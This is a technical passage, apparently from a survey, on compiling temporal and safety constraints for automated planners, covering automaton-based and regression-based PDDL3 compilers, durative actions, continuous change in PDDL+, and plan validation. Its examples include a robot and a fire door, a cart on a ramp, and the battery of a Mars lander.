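The automaton starts in NEVER and reads the trajectory's states in order, beginning with *s*₀. It accepts the trajectory if it ends in NEVER, FIRST or OVER. If the robot opens the fire door, goes through and closes it, the automaton ends in OVER. If the robot then reopens the door, the automaton moves to BROKEN and can't leave. If a porter left the door open before the robot started, the automaton moves to FIRST on reading *s*₀, so the robot may close the door but not reopen it.

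The compiler omits BROKEN, since no path leads from it to acceptance. For each of the other three internal states, it adds one fact for "the automaton is here now" and another for "the automaton was here one step before". The planner works out the "now" facts from definitions such as

now-OVER = door-closed ∧ (before-FIRST ∨ before-OVER),

and every action copies the "now" facts into the "before" facts. The new goal is

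at-ward ∧ (now-NEVER ∨ now-FIRST ∨ now-OVER).

Once the robot has opened the door a second time, all three "now" facts are false and stay false, so no continuation of the plan can reach the goal. The compiler can also add a precondition to every action requiring at least one of these facts to be true. The planner then abandons the plan immediately, as TLPlan does when a label becomes FALSE.

Baier and McIlraith's *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search* includes a version without quantifiers that updates the automaton facts through conditional effects, which occur only if a condition holds when the agent acts. For *n* actions, |*Q*| internal states and transition conditions of length at most ℓ, this version has size O(*n*|*Q*|2^ℓ). The size is exponential in ℓ because the compiler must work out the condition under which each action makes a whole combination of facts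 true, and that condition can grow exponentially with the number of facts. The version with definitions has size only O(*n*|*Q*|ℓ).

Stefan Edelkamp's translation for MIPS-XXL, also from 2006, uses Büchi automata, which read infinite sequences. Baier and McIlraith object that a Büchi automaton accepts only if it visits accepting states infinitely often, so there is no final state toward which a heuristic can guide the search. In the competition, MIPS-XXL avoided this problem by checking acceptance only at the end of the plan.

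A compiler can sometimes detect that a goal is impossible before the search begins by checking the goal's automaton for finite sequences. For example, the automaton for the endless patrol between depot and ward, with each move due in the next step, has no accepting state.

### How large the automaton can become

In the worst case, the number of internal states grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Suppose the robot must visit ten rooms in any order, ◇*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇*p*₁₀. A single automaton needs a state for each combination of rooms the robot may have visited, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Baier and McIlraith avoid this by building one automaton for each ◇*pᵢ* and requiring all ten to accept. Each needs only two internal states, so the total is 20. This method works for any combination of temporal formulas with "and", "or" and "not", but it can't split a formula inside a temporal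 operator.

Their automata also save space by being nondeterministic, meaning that several internal states can be active at once. Take the requirement that an alarm sound at some point and a nurse be in the ward exactly ten steps later. A nondeterministic automaton can count from every alarm at once, so 12 internal states are enough. A deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one internal state at a time, has to record which of the last ten steps had an alarm, and that again takes at least 1,024 internal states.

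The goals Baier and McIlraith tried did not cause such growth. In their experiments with quantified formulas, the number of internal states never exceeded the size of the formula. They compared a version of the heuristic planner FF on the translated problems with TLPlan on the originals.

| Domain | Problems | Solved by FF | Solved by TLPlan | FF at least 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZenoTravel (travel agency) | 25 | 21 | 9 | 8 of 9 |
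| Logistics (parcel delivery) | 23 | 23 | 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Robot building | 16 | 16 | 9 | 5 of 9 |

The last column covers the 35 problems that both planners solved, and the two plans had the same length in 27 of them. TLPlan did this well only because Baier and McIlraith added search advice by hand, without which it exceeded its memory limit on most of the goals. They wrote the test problems themselves because no standard set existed, and they admit that it is easy to invent problems that favour a heuristic planner over one without heuristics. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of a distance estimate than for the value of their particular translation.

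### Translating without an automaton

Apart from deadlines and final-state goals, PDDL3 has only five operators, so a compiler can treat each separately instead of using a method for arbitrary formulas. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) does this for preferences. The compiler checks how each action can affect each constraint. For "always, the fire door is closed", *open door* is a violator, because it will certainly break the constraint. For "always, the fire door or the smoke door is closed", the same action is only a threat, because the smoke door may be closed. An action that cannot affect the constraint is neutral, and the compiler adds nothing to it for that constraint. The compiler needs at most two extra facts per constraint, whereas an automaton needs facts for every internal state.

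Bonassi and colleagues adapted the idea to hard constraints in a compiler called TCORE. It treats safety constraints differently from constraints that need a later achievement:

- "Always", "at-most-once" and "sometime-before" are invariant constraints. TCORE adds preconditions that block any action that would violate one.
- "Sometime" and "sometime-after" are landmark constraints, which require the plan to pass through a certain condition. TCORE adds a fact that records whether the plan has satisfied the constraint so far, and adds that fact to the goal.

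To block a violation in time, TCORE has to know before an action what will be true after it. It uses regression, as Weld and Etzioni's planner does when it evades a threat. For a formula φ and an action *a*, the regression R(φ, *a*) is the condition that must hold before *a* for φ to hold afterwards. A single fact *f* is true after *a* if *a* makes it true, or if it was already true and *a* does not make it false:

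R(*f*, *a*) = Γ_f(*a*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ_¬f(*a*)).

Here Γ_f(*a*) is the condition under which *a* makes *f* true, and Γ_¬f(*a*) is the condition under which *a* makes it false. To regress a longer formula, TCORE replaces each fact in it with this expression.

### The fire door under TCORE

The action *open door* always makes door-closed false and never makes it true. R(door-closed, *open door*) is therefore FALSE ∨ (door-closed ∧ ¬TRUE), which simplifies to FALSE. TCORE adds FALSE as a precondition of *open door*, so the robot can never open the door.

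For `(at-most-once (door-open))`, TCORE adds a fact `seen`, which records whether the door has ever been open. It forbids an action *a* whenever

R(door-open, *a*) ∧ seen ∧ ¬door-open

holds, meaning that the door has been open before, is not open now, and would be open after the action. For *open door*, the regression is TRUE, and the door is never open when the robot can perform the action. The condition reduces to `seen`.

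| Action | R(door-closed, *a*) | Added for "always door-closed" | Added for "at-most-once door-open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *open door* | FALSE | precondition FALSE | precondition ¬seen, effect seen |
| *go through* | door-closed | nothing | nothing |
| *close door* | TRUE | nothing | nothing |

Going through the door doesn't open or close it, so the regression of door-closed is door-closed itself. TCORE skips the precondition in such cases because the constraint already held in the previous state. It checks the initial state separately. If the door is initially open, TCORE reports that no plan satisfies "always door-closed", and for "at-most-once" it makes `seen` true from the start.

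For a landmark constraint, TCORE changes the goal instead. Given `(sometime-after (door-open) (door-closed))`, it adds a fact `hold`, which is true at the start because the constraint requires nothing until the door is open. *Open door* makes `hold` false, *close door* makes it true again, and the goal requires `hold` to be true. The robot can therefore leave the door open for a while but must close it before finishing.

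### The 2021 results

The 2006 competition had used the five operators in classical problems only as preferences, so Bonassi and colleagues had to create problems with hard constraints. They ran planners that support preferences on the competition problems for 30 minutes each, and kept up to five of the plans that satisfied the most preferences. For each plan, they turned every preference it satisfied into a hard constraint. This produced 416 problems, all solvable.

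The experiments compared TCORE with two automaton compilers and three planners with built-in support for PDDL3. The exponential compiler is Baier and McIlraith's. The polynomial compiler, by Jorge Torres and Baier, avoids exponential growth but adds bookkeeping actions that update the automaton between the original problem's actions. All three compilers passed their output to the planner LAMA. Each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory.

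| Problems solved with | Rover (of 94) | TPP (of 98) | Trucks (of 79) | Openstack (of 90) | Storage (of 55) | Total (of 416) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCORE | 92 | 22 | 78 | 88 | 31 | 311 |
| Exponential compiler | 35 | 58 | 41 | 78 | 23 | 235 |
| OPTIC | 33 | 9 | 67 | 89 | 30 | 228 |
| MIPS-XXL | 11 | 1 | 29 | 89 | 13 | 143 |
| SGPlan | 0 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 14 | 50 |
| Polynomial compiler | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 19 |

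SGPlan, the winner of the Constraints category in 2006, solved the fewest problems of the three planners with built-in support for constraints. OPTIC and SGPlan did better on problems with only invariant constraints than on those with landmark constraints. The way the problems were made may favour the compilers, because LAMA, which solved the compiled problems, was also one of the planners that produced the original plans. This can't explain TCORE's lead over the other compilers, because LAMA solved their output too.

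The polynomial compiler did much worse than the exponential one despite its better guarantee. Bonassi, Scala and Gerevini, in *Planning with PDDL3 Qualitative Constraints for Cost-Optimal Solutions Through Compilation*, explain that formulas from PDDL3 constraints do not trigger the exponential growth. They ran the three compilers on the same 416 problems with planners that guarantee an optimal plan. With SYM-K, the better planner for TCORE, TCORE solved 277 problems, the exponential compiler 55 and the polynomial one 3. TCORE's output was also far smaller. In Rover, for example, it averaged 876 effects, compared with about 156,000 for the exponential compiler. TCORE solved only 34 fewer problems with SYM-K than with LAMA, which suggests to them that satisfying the constraints is often harder than finding an optimal plan.

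TCORE did badly in TPP because it starts by grounding the problem, which means writing out every action once for each possible combination of objects. It did not finish this step on several TPP problems. The exponential compiler works on the general action descriptions and was able to start planning.

### Translating without listing every action

*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that do not need grounding. "Lifted" means that actions keep their variables, as in *open*(*d*) for any door *d*.

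LiftedTCORE extends regression to such actions. Suppose the fire door must stay closed. The action *open*(*d*) makes closed(fire door) false only if *d* is the fire door, so the regression is

closed(fire door) ∧ *d* ≠ fire door.

A single precondition on the general action now covers every door in the hospital, whereas TCORE would first write out a separate *open* action for each door.

The other compiler, LCC (Lifted Constraint Compiler), does not use regression. It adds the same preconditions and effects to every action and detects a violation one step late. For "always door-closed", every action gets the precondition door-closed. The robot can still open the door, but it can then do nothing else, not even close it. The last action would otherwise go unchecked, so LCC requires every plan to end with an added action, *fin*, that has the same preconditions.

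LCC's running time is O(*n*ₐ + *n*_c), where *n*ₐ is the number of actions and *n*_c the number of constraints. This counts attaching the whole list of additions to an action as one operation. Written out in full, the additions grow with the product of the two numbers. LiftedTCORE takes

O(*n*_c *n*_f^b + *n*ₐ *n*_c *n*_f² *n*_k),

where *n*_f is the number of facts, *n*_k the largest number of objects in a fact, and *b* a limit on how deeply a constraint nests "for every" and "for some". The first term is the cost of checking the initial state, and the second is the cost of regressing every constraint through every action.

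Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the compilers with LAMA on 280 new problems from the seven domains of the latest planning competition. Half had constraints with quantifiers. They chose constraints that ruled out the shortest plan for the unconstrained problem. In one puzzle, forbidding a robot to stop on one square lengthened the shortest solution from two moves to four.

| | LCC | TCORE | LiftedTCORE | Exponential |
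|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, all 280 problems | 246 | 245 | 238 | 158 |
| Solved, the 200 problems that all four support | 173 | 173 | 165 | 158 |

The exponential compiler could not process two domains, which explains most of its deficit. The other totals are close, although the outputs differ greatly in size. For constraints without quantifiers, TCORE produced about 21,000 actions on average and took 4.5 seconds, whereas LiftedTCORE produced 7 actions in 0.023 seconds and LCC 8 in 0.003 seconds. The smaller output helped little because LAMA grounds the problem itself before searching. Mantenoglou and colleagues expect a greater benefit once planners that work without grounding can handle complex preconditions and conditional effects.

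LCC's delay can make the planner examine many more states. In one domain with quantified constraints, LAMA examined about 408,000 states on average after LCC and 224 after LiftedTCORE. Planning was faster with LiftedTCORE in 161 of the 234 problems that LAMA solved with both. LAMA still solved more problems overall with LCC, because LiftedTCORE's longer formulas sometimes slowed it down.

The new problems contain only one constraint each on average. The results were quite different on the 2021 problems, some of which have hundreds. The test omitted Openstack because its problems are already grounded. Of the remaining 326 problems, TCORE solved 227, the exponential compiler 161, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. Neither lifted compiler could process the Storage problems, but both also did badly elsewhere. A general action must include the additions for every constraint that any of its instances might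 affect, and LAMA often ran out of memory before it began to search. TCORE's grounded actions include only the few additions they need. For a hospital with a long list of rules, TCORE is probably still the better choice if grounding is feasible.

### Blocking a violation or spoiling the goal

Robots that handle objects often have to compute grasps, positions and paths during the search. A compiler can't ground these problems in advance because the list of objects is still incomplete. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) presents SAM-TD, a compiler for this setting. It translates each LTLf constraint into a deterministic automaton and regresses the automaton's transition conditions through the ungrounded actions.

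SAM-TD adds a fact, `Valid`, that is true at the start and that the goal requires. An action that breaks a constraint can still be applied, but it makes `Valid` false, and no action can make it true again. Under "always door-closed", the robot could open the door, but no plan that did so could reach the goal. Even a heuristic that ignores how actions make facts false gives states where `Valid` is false an infinite distance to the goal, because no action makes `Valid` true. The planner therefore discards these states before computing grasps and paths.

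Zaman and Neary compared this with a version that blocks violations through preconditions, as TCORE does. Both versions accept the same plans. But the added preconditions contain "or", and Fast Downward, a widely used planner, copies the action once for each combination of alternatives. *m* constraints with *d* alternatives each can produce *dᵐ* copies, so ten constraints with three alternatives each could turn one action into 59,049. The blocking version ran out of time with only a few constraints in two test environments and out of memory in the third.

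They also compared seven compilers on six PDDL3 problems from the 2006 competition, each at five levels of difficulty, with up to 128 constraints. SAM-TD, TCORE, the exponential compiler and Plan4Past solved all 30 cases. Plan4Past implements the translation from *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*, which adds facts in proportion to the number of "yesterday" and "since" operators in the formula. LiftedTCORE and LCC each solved 22, and both ran out of memory in Storage when there was more than one constraint. The polynomial compiler solved 15. Six problems are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with what Mantenoglou and colleagues found on the 2021 problems.

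SAM-TD's constraints can refer only to facts about the task, not to the computed geometry. In one test, the constraint uses the fact `InDanger` to require that a block never be in a danger region. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the model sets `InDanger`.

### Constraints on actions

All these compilers handle constraints on states. If a robot can open a door with a badge or an emergency lever, and the resulting state is the same, such constraints can forbid the lever only if the model includes an extra fact like `door-used`. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2022) lets users refer to actions directly in constraints. It keeps the five operators and adds two, `always-next` and `pattern`. `pattern` requires certain actions to occur in a given order, possibly with others in between.

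Their compiler, PAC-C, needs no regression because each constraint names the action to modify. To forbid using the lever, it deletes that action. For "at most once", it adds a fact that must be false before the action and that the action makes true. The constraint `(always-next go-through close-door)` requires the robot to close the door immediately after passing through it. PAC-C makes *go through* set a fact `request` to true, and only *close door* makes it false again. While `request` is true, the robot can perform only *close door*, and the goal requires `request` to be false. The compiled plan has the same length as the original.

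Bonassi and colleagues tested these constraints as search advice rather than as safety rules. They wrote constraints by hand for 160 problems from the 2006 competition domains. In Storage, for instance, hoists had to fill the areas furthest from the entrance first and could lift each crate only once, which kept them from blocking their own way. LAMA solved 135 problems without advice and 152 with it. All the additional solutions were in Trucks and Storage, where the advice was meant to help LAMA find a plan at all.

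In the other three domains, LAMA could already solve every problem, and the advice was meant to improve the plans. In TPP, the advice shortened 25 of the 30 plans, and plans had 40 fewer actions on average. In Trucks and Storage, plans became slightly longer on average.

Bonassi and colleagues also wrote the same advice as constraints on states, which PDDL3 could express for only three of the domains. In those three, LAMA solved 75 of 100 problems without advice, 86 with TCORE and 92 with PAC-C. With the advice in LTLf and the exponential compiler, LAMA solved 66 of the 160 problems, fewer than with no advice. The way a constraint is written can therefore determine whether it helps or hinders the search. As with TLPlan's competition results, part of the gain is due to the people who wrote the advice.

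*Polyscene* (2026) combines state and action constraints in a planner that generates possible futures for scenario exercises. These exercises have no single goal state, so the planner accepts any final state and limits the plan's total cost. The constraints and preferences determine which events a scenario must include and which conditions it must respect.

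## Conditions that must hold while actions and processes are under way

TCORE and the other compilers for classical problems treat each action as a single step, so a condition can fail only when an action changes it. Real actions take time, so a condition can also fail while one is under way. While one robot disinfects a corridor, another may open the fire door, and a battery may run low even when no action starts or ends.

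### Durative actions

PDDL2.1, the version of the planning language for the 2002 competition, introduced durative actions, which have a start, an end and a duration. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, define three kinds of condition for them. A disinfection robot could use all three:

```
(:durative-action disinfect
  :parameters ()
  :duration (= ?duration 4)
  :condition (and (at start (corridor-empty))
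                  (over all (door-closed))
                  (over all (lamp-on))
                  (at end (nurse-present)))
  :effect (and (at start (lamp-on))
               (at end (not (lamp-on)))
               (at end (corridor-clean))))
```

The corridor must be empty when the robot begins, and a nurse must be there to inspect it when the robot finishes. The two `over all` conditions are invariant conditions, which must hold throughout the action.

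The `over all` period excludes both endpoints. Excluding the start allows an action to create its own invariant. Here the lamp need not be on beforehand, because the robot switches it on as the action begins. Excluding the end allows another action to begin as this one finishes. In Fox and Long's example, a truck must stay at the loading point while a crane loads it, but may drive off the instant loading finishes.

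An engineer who wants to include the endpoints must write the condition three times, once with each label. The truck could then leave only after the loading had ended, because Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule forbids an action from relying on a fact at the instant another action changes it.

PDDL2.1 has no label for part of an action, such as its first two minutes. David Smith criticised this in a commentary, *The Case for Durative Actions* (2003). Fox and Long had argued that an engineer could split the action into shorter ones, but Smith found this cumbersome and pointed out that the agent may be unable to control the parts separately. *Symbolic Pattern Temporal Numeric Planning with Intermediate Conditions and Effects* (2026) extends a planning method to handle conditions and effects at points within an action.

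### When a second robot opens the door

To check a plan with durative actions, Fox and Long convert it into a plan of instantaneous actions. Each durative action becomes a start action and an end action. Between every two successive happenings in its duration, they insert a checking action, which has the invariant as its precondition and no effects. They place this action exactly midway because a check at the happening itself could read a fact while another action was changing it.

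Suppose the robot disinfects from minute 1 to minute 5, and a second robot opens the fire door instantaneously.

| Second robot | Happenings | Checks of door-closed | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| opens the door at 3 | 1, 3, 5 | true at 2, false at 4 | invalid |
| opens it at 3, closes it at 4 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | true at 2, false at 3.5, true at 4.5 | invalid |
| opens it at 1 | 1, 5 | false at 3 | invalid |
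| opens it at 5 | 1, 5 | true at 3 | valid |

Facts change only at happenings, so one check between each pair of consecutive happenings is enough to find every violation. A planner can apply the same test during its search by keeping a list of the actions under way and rejecting any action that would make one of their invariants false. Fox and Long require a valid plan to include the end of every action it starts, so a planner can't avoid an invariant by ending the plan early.

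An invariant applies only while its action is running. The disinfection robot's invariant does not require the door to be closed before minute 1 or from minute 5 on, and a plan without disinfection may leave the door open all day. The constraint `(always (door-closed))` applies throughout the plan, so it would also rule out the last plan in the table, which ends with the door open. The invariant is enough if the door must be closed only for disinfection, but a door that must stay closed in case of fire needs `always`.

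### A limit that fails between two checks

Checking at or between happenings is not enough for numbers that change continuously. Suppose a cart rolls up a ramp and back down, and its position in metres after *t* seconds is

*x* = 10*t* − *t*².

The cart starts at 0, turns around at 25 metres after 5 seconds and returns to 0 after 10 seconds. A rule limits it to *x* ≤ 20. The cart breaks this rule when *t*² − 10*t* + 20 < 0, which is from about 2.76 to 7.24 seconds (5 ± √5).

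If the only happenings are at 0 and 10 seconds, the limit holds at both. The constraint `(always (<= (x) 20))` is therefore satisfied under Gerevini and Long's 2005 definition, which refers only to the states at happenings. A check at the midpoint, 5 seconds, would find the violation, but only by luck. If the cart kept rolling until 15 seconds, the midpoint check would come at 7.5 seconds, when *x* is 18.75. Since *x* is −75 at 15 seconds, all three checks would pass despite the violation.

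For continuous change, Fox and Long therefore require an invariant to hold at every moment of its period. A program can check this by finding when the quantity equals the limit, as the calculation above does for the cart. This is easy for a quadratic function but can be very hard in general.

The problem also arises in practice. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) describes a simplified model of Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery must never fall below a safety level. In one plan, the battery starts 45 per cent full and falls to a low of about 20 per cent 2.95 hours after dawn, when rising solar power catches up with demand. No lander activity starts or ends then, and the charge is well above the minimum at the endpoints.

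Engineers can sometimes avoid modeling continuous change by conservatively treating it as happening at an action's start or end. In their 2003 paper, Fox and Long modeled a rover's actions as consuming all their energy at the start and producing energy only at the end, so that no action in a plan uses energy the rover doesn't have yet.

The same caution is unsafe for an upper limit. Suppose a battery holds 90 units and has a capacity of 100. The rover digs for ten hours, using 20 units in all, and recharges for the first hour, gaining 25. After that hour the model shows 90 − 20 + 25 = 95, but the digging has used only 2 units so far, so the true figure would be 113. Fox and Long solve this by treating free storage space as a second resource, which recharging uses up at its start.

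### Why endpoints are enough for straight lines

If a quantity changes at a constant rate, checking a limit at both ends of a period is enough. Any moment between *t*₁ and *t*₂ can be written as (1 − λ)*t*₁ + λ*t*₂ with λ between 0 and 1. Since *x* follows a straight line, its value then is

(1 − λ)*x*(*t*₁) + λ*x*(*t*₂),

and if both *x*(*t*₁) and *x*(*t*₂) are at most 20, so is this average. If the rate changes at a happening, the program applies the test to each straight piece. The midway check alone would not do. A value that rises steadily from 0 to 30 is only 15 at the midpoint.

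The argument covers upper and lower limits and any combination of them with "and". It fails for "or", since a lift that must be either below 2 metres or above 8 satisfies the rule on the ground and at 10 metres but breaks it on the way between them. It also fails for "not equal", since a value that must not equal 5 passes through 5 when it rises from 4 to 6. *Mixed Propositional Metric Temporal Logic*, by To, Roberts and colleagues, handles this case by requiring the value to stay entirely above or entirely below the forbidden one, and shows that each such comparison takes constant time.

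The rule for strict limits has a small gap. When a period excludes its endpoints, the rule lets the value equal the limit at an endpoint, which is right if the rest of the line is on the permitted side. But as worded, it also accepts a line that equals the limit at both endpoints and therefore throughout the period. A program that checks `over all` conditions, which exclude their endpoints, should also check that the value is strictly within the limit at at least one endpoint.

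### Processes and events

In PDDL2.1, all change comes from the agent's actions. Fox and Long's 2006 paper presented PDDL+, which adds processes and events. A process changes numbers continuously for as long as its precondition holds, and if several processes affect one number, their rates add up. An event is an instantaneous change that happens as soon as its precondition becomes true. The planner can't choose or postpone events, and they don't appear in the plan.

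An event can record a violation, and the goal can then require that no violation has occurred. For the cart, with speed *v*, an engineer could write:

```
(:process rolling
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (moving)
  :effect (and (increase (x) (* #t (v)))
               (decrease (v) (* #t 2))))

(:event too-far
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (ok) (> (x) 20))
  :effect (not (ok)))
```

The symbol `#t` stands for elapsed time, so *x* grows at the rate *v* while *v* falls by 2 each second. Like `Valid` in SAM-TD, the fact `ok` is required by the goal and cannot be restored, but here it is made false by an event rather than an action. If `too-far` were an action, the planner could leave it out of the plan.

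Fox and Long use a similar device to translate durative actions into PDDL+. A process advances a clock that measures how long the action has been running. If the action's invariant fails before the time is up, an event sets the clock past the action's full duration. The action can then never end, so the plan cannot reach the goal, which requires every action to have ended.

An event like `too-far` also applies when no action is under way. In the published lander model, the safety level for the battery is an `over all` condition of each of the five actions. At night, a process drains the battery to heat the lander even if it is otherwise idle. The model would therefore allow the charge to fall below the safety level between two actions, although Fox and Long describe the limit as one that must never be broken. A single event that monitors the battery would enforce the limit between actions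 as well.

*Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (Micheli, Scala and Valentini, 2026) turns the idea into a complete compiler for PDDL2.1 problems whose numbers change only at happenings. For each durative action, an event makes `ok` false if the action's invariant is false while the action is running. The compiler also gives every fact and number a set of locks, which actions close when they read or change it. The locks enforce the "no moving targets" rule, and another event reopens them whenever time advances.

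The compiled problem is only polynomially larger than the original, and every plan for it corresponds to a valid plan for the original. The one assumption is that no action overlaps with another run of itself. In experiments on problems with time and numbers, PDDL+ planners were unexpectedly competitive with the best temporal planners and often did better.

### Planning with exact lines or with time steps

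When quantities change at constant rates, a planner can treat the timing of a plan as a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard software solves exactly. Suppose a cart moves at 4 metres per second from time *t*₁ to *t*₂ and must stay within 20 metres of its starting point. Because the rate is constant, it is enough to check the limit at the endpoints, so the limit becomes the single inequality 4(*t*₂ − *t*₁) ≤ 20. The planner discards a partial plan if its inequalities have no solution.

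To and colleagues name POPF and COLIN as planners that use linear programming for such change. Solving many linear programs is slow, and *Efficient Temporal Piecewise-Linear Numeric Planning with Lazy Consistency Checking* (2021) reports a planner that spends much less time on them. This planner solved more problems than the other leading planners that handle time and numbers.

The guarantee is exact if the change is linear, but if the engineer has approximated a curve with straight lines, it applies only to those lines. Suppose the cart's limit were 24.5 metres, which the cart exceeds from about 4.29 to 5.71 seconds. Straight lines joining its positions at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds never rise above 24 metres, so the planner would find no violation.

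Other planners divide time into steps of length δ and check conditions at each step. They can miss a violation between steps, as the same example shows with steps of 2 seconds. They may also compute values inexactly. In the version of PDDL+ that Micheli and colleagues use, a number changes during each step at the rate it had when the step began. For the cart with δ = 1, this gives *x* = 30 after 5 seconds instead of 25, an error on the safe side. But for a cart that accelerates from rest by 2 metres per second each second, it gives a position of 20 after 5 seconds instead of 25, so a limit of 20 would hold in the model when the cart was 5 metres past it.

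This error does not affect the compiler of Micheli and colleagues, because its only continuous quantities are clocks that run at a constant rate. The step size δ still affects completeness. They prove that every valid temporal plan has a counterpart if δ is small enough, so failing to find a plan with one-minute steps does not prove that none exists.

Discretisation makes more planners available. In *A Practical Approach to Discretised PDDL+ Problems by Translation to Numeric Planning*, Percassi, Scala and Vallati translate discretised PDDL+ problems into numeric planning problems, which have no continuous time. *A Structure Sensitive Translation from Hybrid to Numeric Planning* presents a more compact translation that performed better than the earlier ones.

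A separate program can check a finished plan for violations between steps. *CASP Solutions for Planning in Hybrid Domains* (2017) describes a system that translates a PDDL+ problem into logical rules and numerical constraints, then uses a constraint solver to search for values that satisfy them all. The constraints enforce each invariant only at the beginning and end of every state, so the solver may produce an invalid plan. The system returns a plan only after VAL, a validator that Fox and Long developed with Howey, has checked what happens within each state.

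### What a validator guarantees

VAL works out which events a plan will trigger and simulates the processes numerically, so its results are accurate only to within a tolerance. Fox and Long give the example of a plan that is correct only if an action happens at exactly time √2. A planner that writes times as decimals has to approximate this, for example as 1.41, and a validator with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts the approximation. The same tolerance could let a value slightly above a safety limit pass, so an engineer should set the limit below the true one by more than the tolerance.

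The validator also needs a minimum gap between actions that interfere with each other, and VAL rejects valid plans if this gap is set too large. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator that is formally proved correct, except for the code that reads the input files. It uses numbers of unlimited precision. In tests on plans from two temporal planners, it was slower than VAL but always gave the same result. This is good evidence that VAL handles durative actions correctly. The verified validator does not support numeric variables, so it could check the fire door but not the cart.

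For some models, no program can always give an answer. The table separates the question of whether any plan exists from that of whether a given plan is valid.

| Question | Model | Can a program always answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a plan exist? | classical planning | yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| Does a plan exist? | two numeric variables and one fact | no |
| Does a plan exist? | PDDL+ with constant rates, if a number is reset whenever its rate changes | yes |
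| Is this plan valid? | PDDL2.1, change only at happenings | yes, efficiently |
| Is this plan valid? | PDDL2.1, linear or quadratic change that does not interact | yes, efficiently |
| Is this plan valid? | PDDL+ without restrictions | no |

The first two results appear in *Symbolic Pattern Temporal Numeric Planning with Intermediate Conditions and Effects*, and the others come from Fox and Long. *Temporal Numeric Planning with Patterns* (2024) notes that whether a plan exists is also undecidable in general when durations are added to numeric planning.

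A PDDL2.1 plan lists every moment at which the agent starts or ends something, so a validator has a finite list to check. A PDDL+ plan omits its events, and one event can trigger the next without end. Fox and Long prove that this makes validity undecidable. Their proof turns an arbitrary computer program into events, one for each instruction. The plan's only action starts the program, and the goal is that the program halts. A validator for all such plans would therefore have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Fox and Long consider the difficulty avoidable in practice, because numerical methods can simulate a plan efficiently if its events do not set off chains of other events and its functions are polynomials or certain exponentials.

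The decidable version of PDDL+ in the table can still express safety limits. It allows events only if they lead to an error state that the system can never leave, and recording a violation requires no other kind of event. However, it cannot model the lander's battery, because the charge must carry over when the charging rate changes, and this version would force the model to reset it. For the lander, an engineer can therefore check a plan for violations but has no general method that always finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

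### Deadlines and required periods

A condition may have to hold for longer than any single action lasts. To and colleagues describe drones that relay signals from a disaster area to a base. The relay must begin within 60 time units and then continue for 200:

◇[0, 60] □[0, 200] relayed.

The numbers restrict "eventually" and "always" to periods of time. A drone can stay in the air for at most 140 time units, so no drone can keep the relay going for the required period alone, and an invariant of one drone's action could not express the requirement. In the plan, three drones keep the relay going from time 60 to 260 by flying four turns, with one drone flying again after refuelling. Keeping the relay going is therefore a maintenance goal that successive actions have to satisfy together.

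Planners can use such time limits to narrow the search. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) does this with landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every solution. For each landmark, the paper's planner, TempLM, records the earliest and latest times it can become true and when the plan needs it.

In an example from Marzal and colleagues, a truck must deliver a crate within 25 time units. The only route fast enough has two legs of 10 units each, and loading and unloading take 2 units each. Working back from the deadline, TempLM finds that the truck must arrive by 23, reach the halfway stop by 13 and leave by 3. Since loading takes 2 units, only one unit is left for waiting. TempLM discards any partial plan that makes these time limits inconsistent. With a deadline of 40, the truck could also take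 another route, so the halfway stop would no longer be a landmark. They report that TempLM works very well with tight deadlines and less well with loose ones.

Marzal and colleagues show how to represent all ten PDDL3 operators in this way. For `hold-during`, the condition must hold throughout the required period. They also require it to hold in the last state if the plan ends before that period begins. The translation with a dummy fact that Gerevini and Long gave in 2005 would place no requirement on such a plan. The stricter reading is safer if the world stays as the plan leaves it.

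Compilation can also handle numbers and deadlines. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) translates every PDDL3 constraint into ordinary numeric planning, provided that all actions are instantaneous. Like TCORE, its compiler uses regression, which works for numbers as well as facts. If a trolley may never carry more than 20 kilograms and an action adds 5, the limit holds after the action only if load + 5 ≤ 20, so the load beforehand must be at most 15 kilograms.

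An optimised version examines which actions can affect which constraints and produces a much smaller problem. On known benchmarks, Bonassi and colleagues found that their approach clearly outperformed existing planners for the same constraints. Because nothing in these problems changes between happenings, the compiled checks are exact for the trolley's load. They would not detect the cart's violation on the ramp, because no action starts or ends during it.

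## Keeping a condition true when others can change the world

PDDL+ events happen as soon as their preconditions hold, so a program can predict them. It is harder to predict whether a nurse will prop the fire door open. For exogenous events like this, which the agent does not cause, the model specifies only which are possible in each state. The agent therefore needs a control, which chooses actions based on the current state, instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

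### Why "always eventually" can ask too much

In *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, Baral and Eiter consider an agent that has to keep a room clean. The formula □clean fails as soon as someone spills coffee. On an infinite sequence, the weaker □◇clean lets the room get dirty as long as it is always clean again later.

The weaker formula sets no limit on how long the room may stay dirty, and it can still be too strict. If people use the room constantly and the agent may not clean while they are there, the room never becomes clean and the agent violates the formula through no fault of its own. Similarly, a customer service department that answers messages as quickly as possible violates "always eventually, the inbox is empty" if they arrive faster than it can answer them. A department that never opens a message also violates the formula, which can't distinguish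 the two cases because a trajectory records the states but not who caused the changes.

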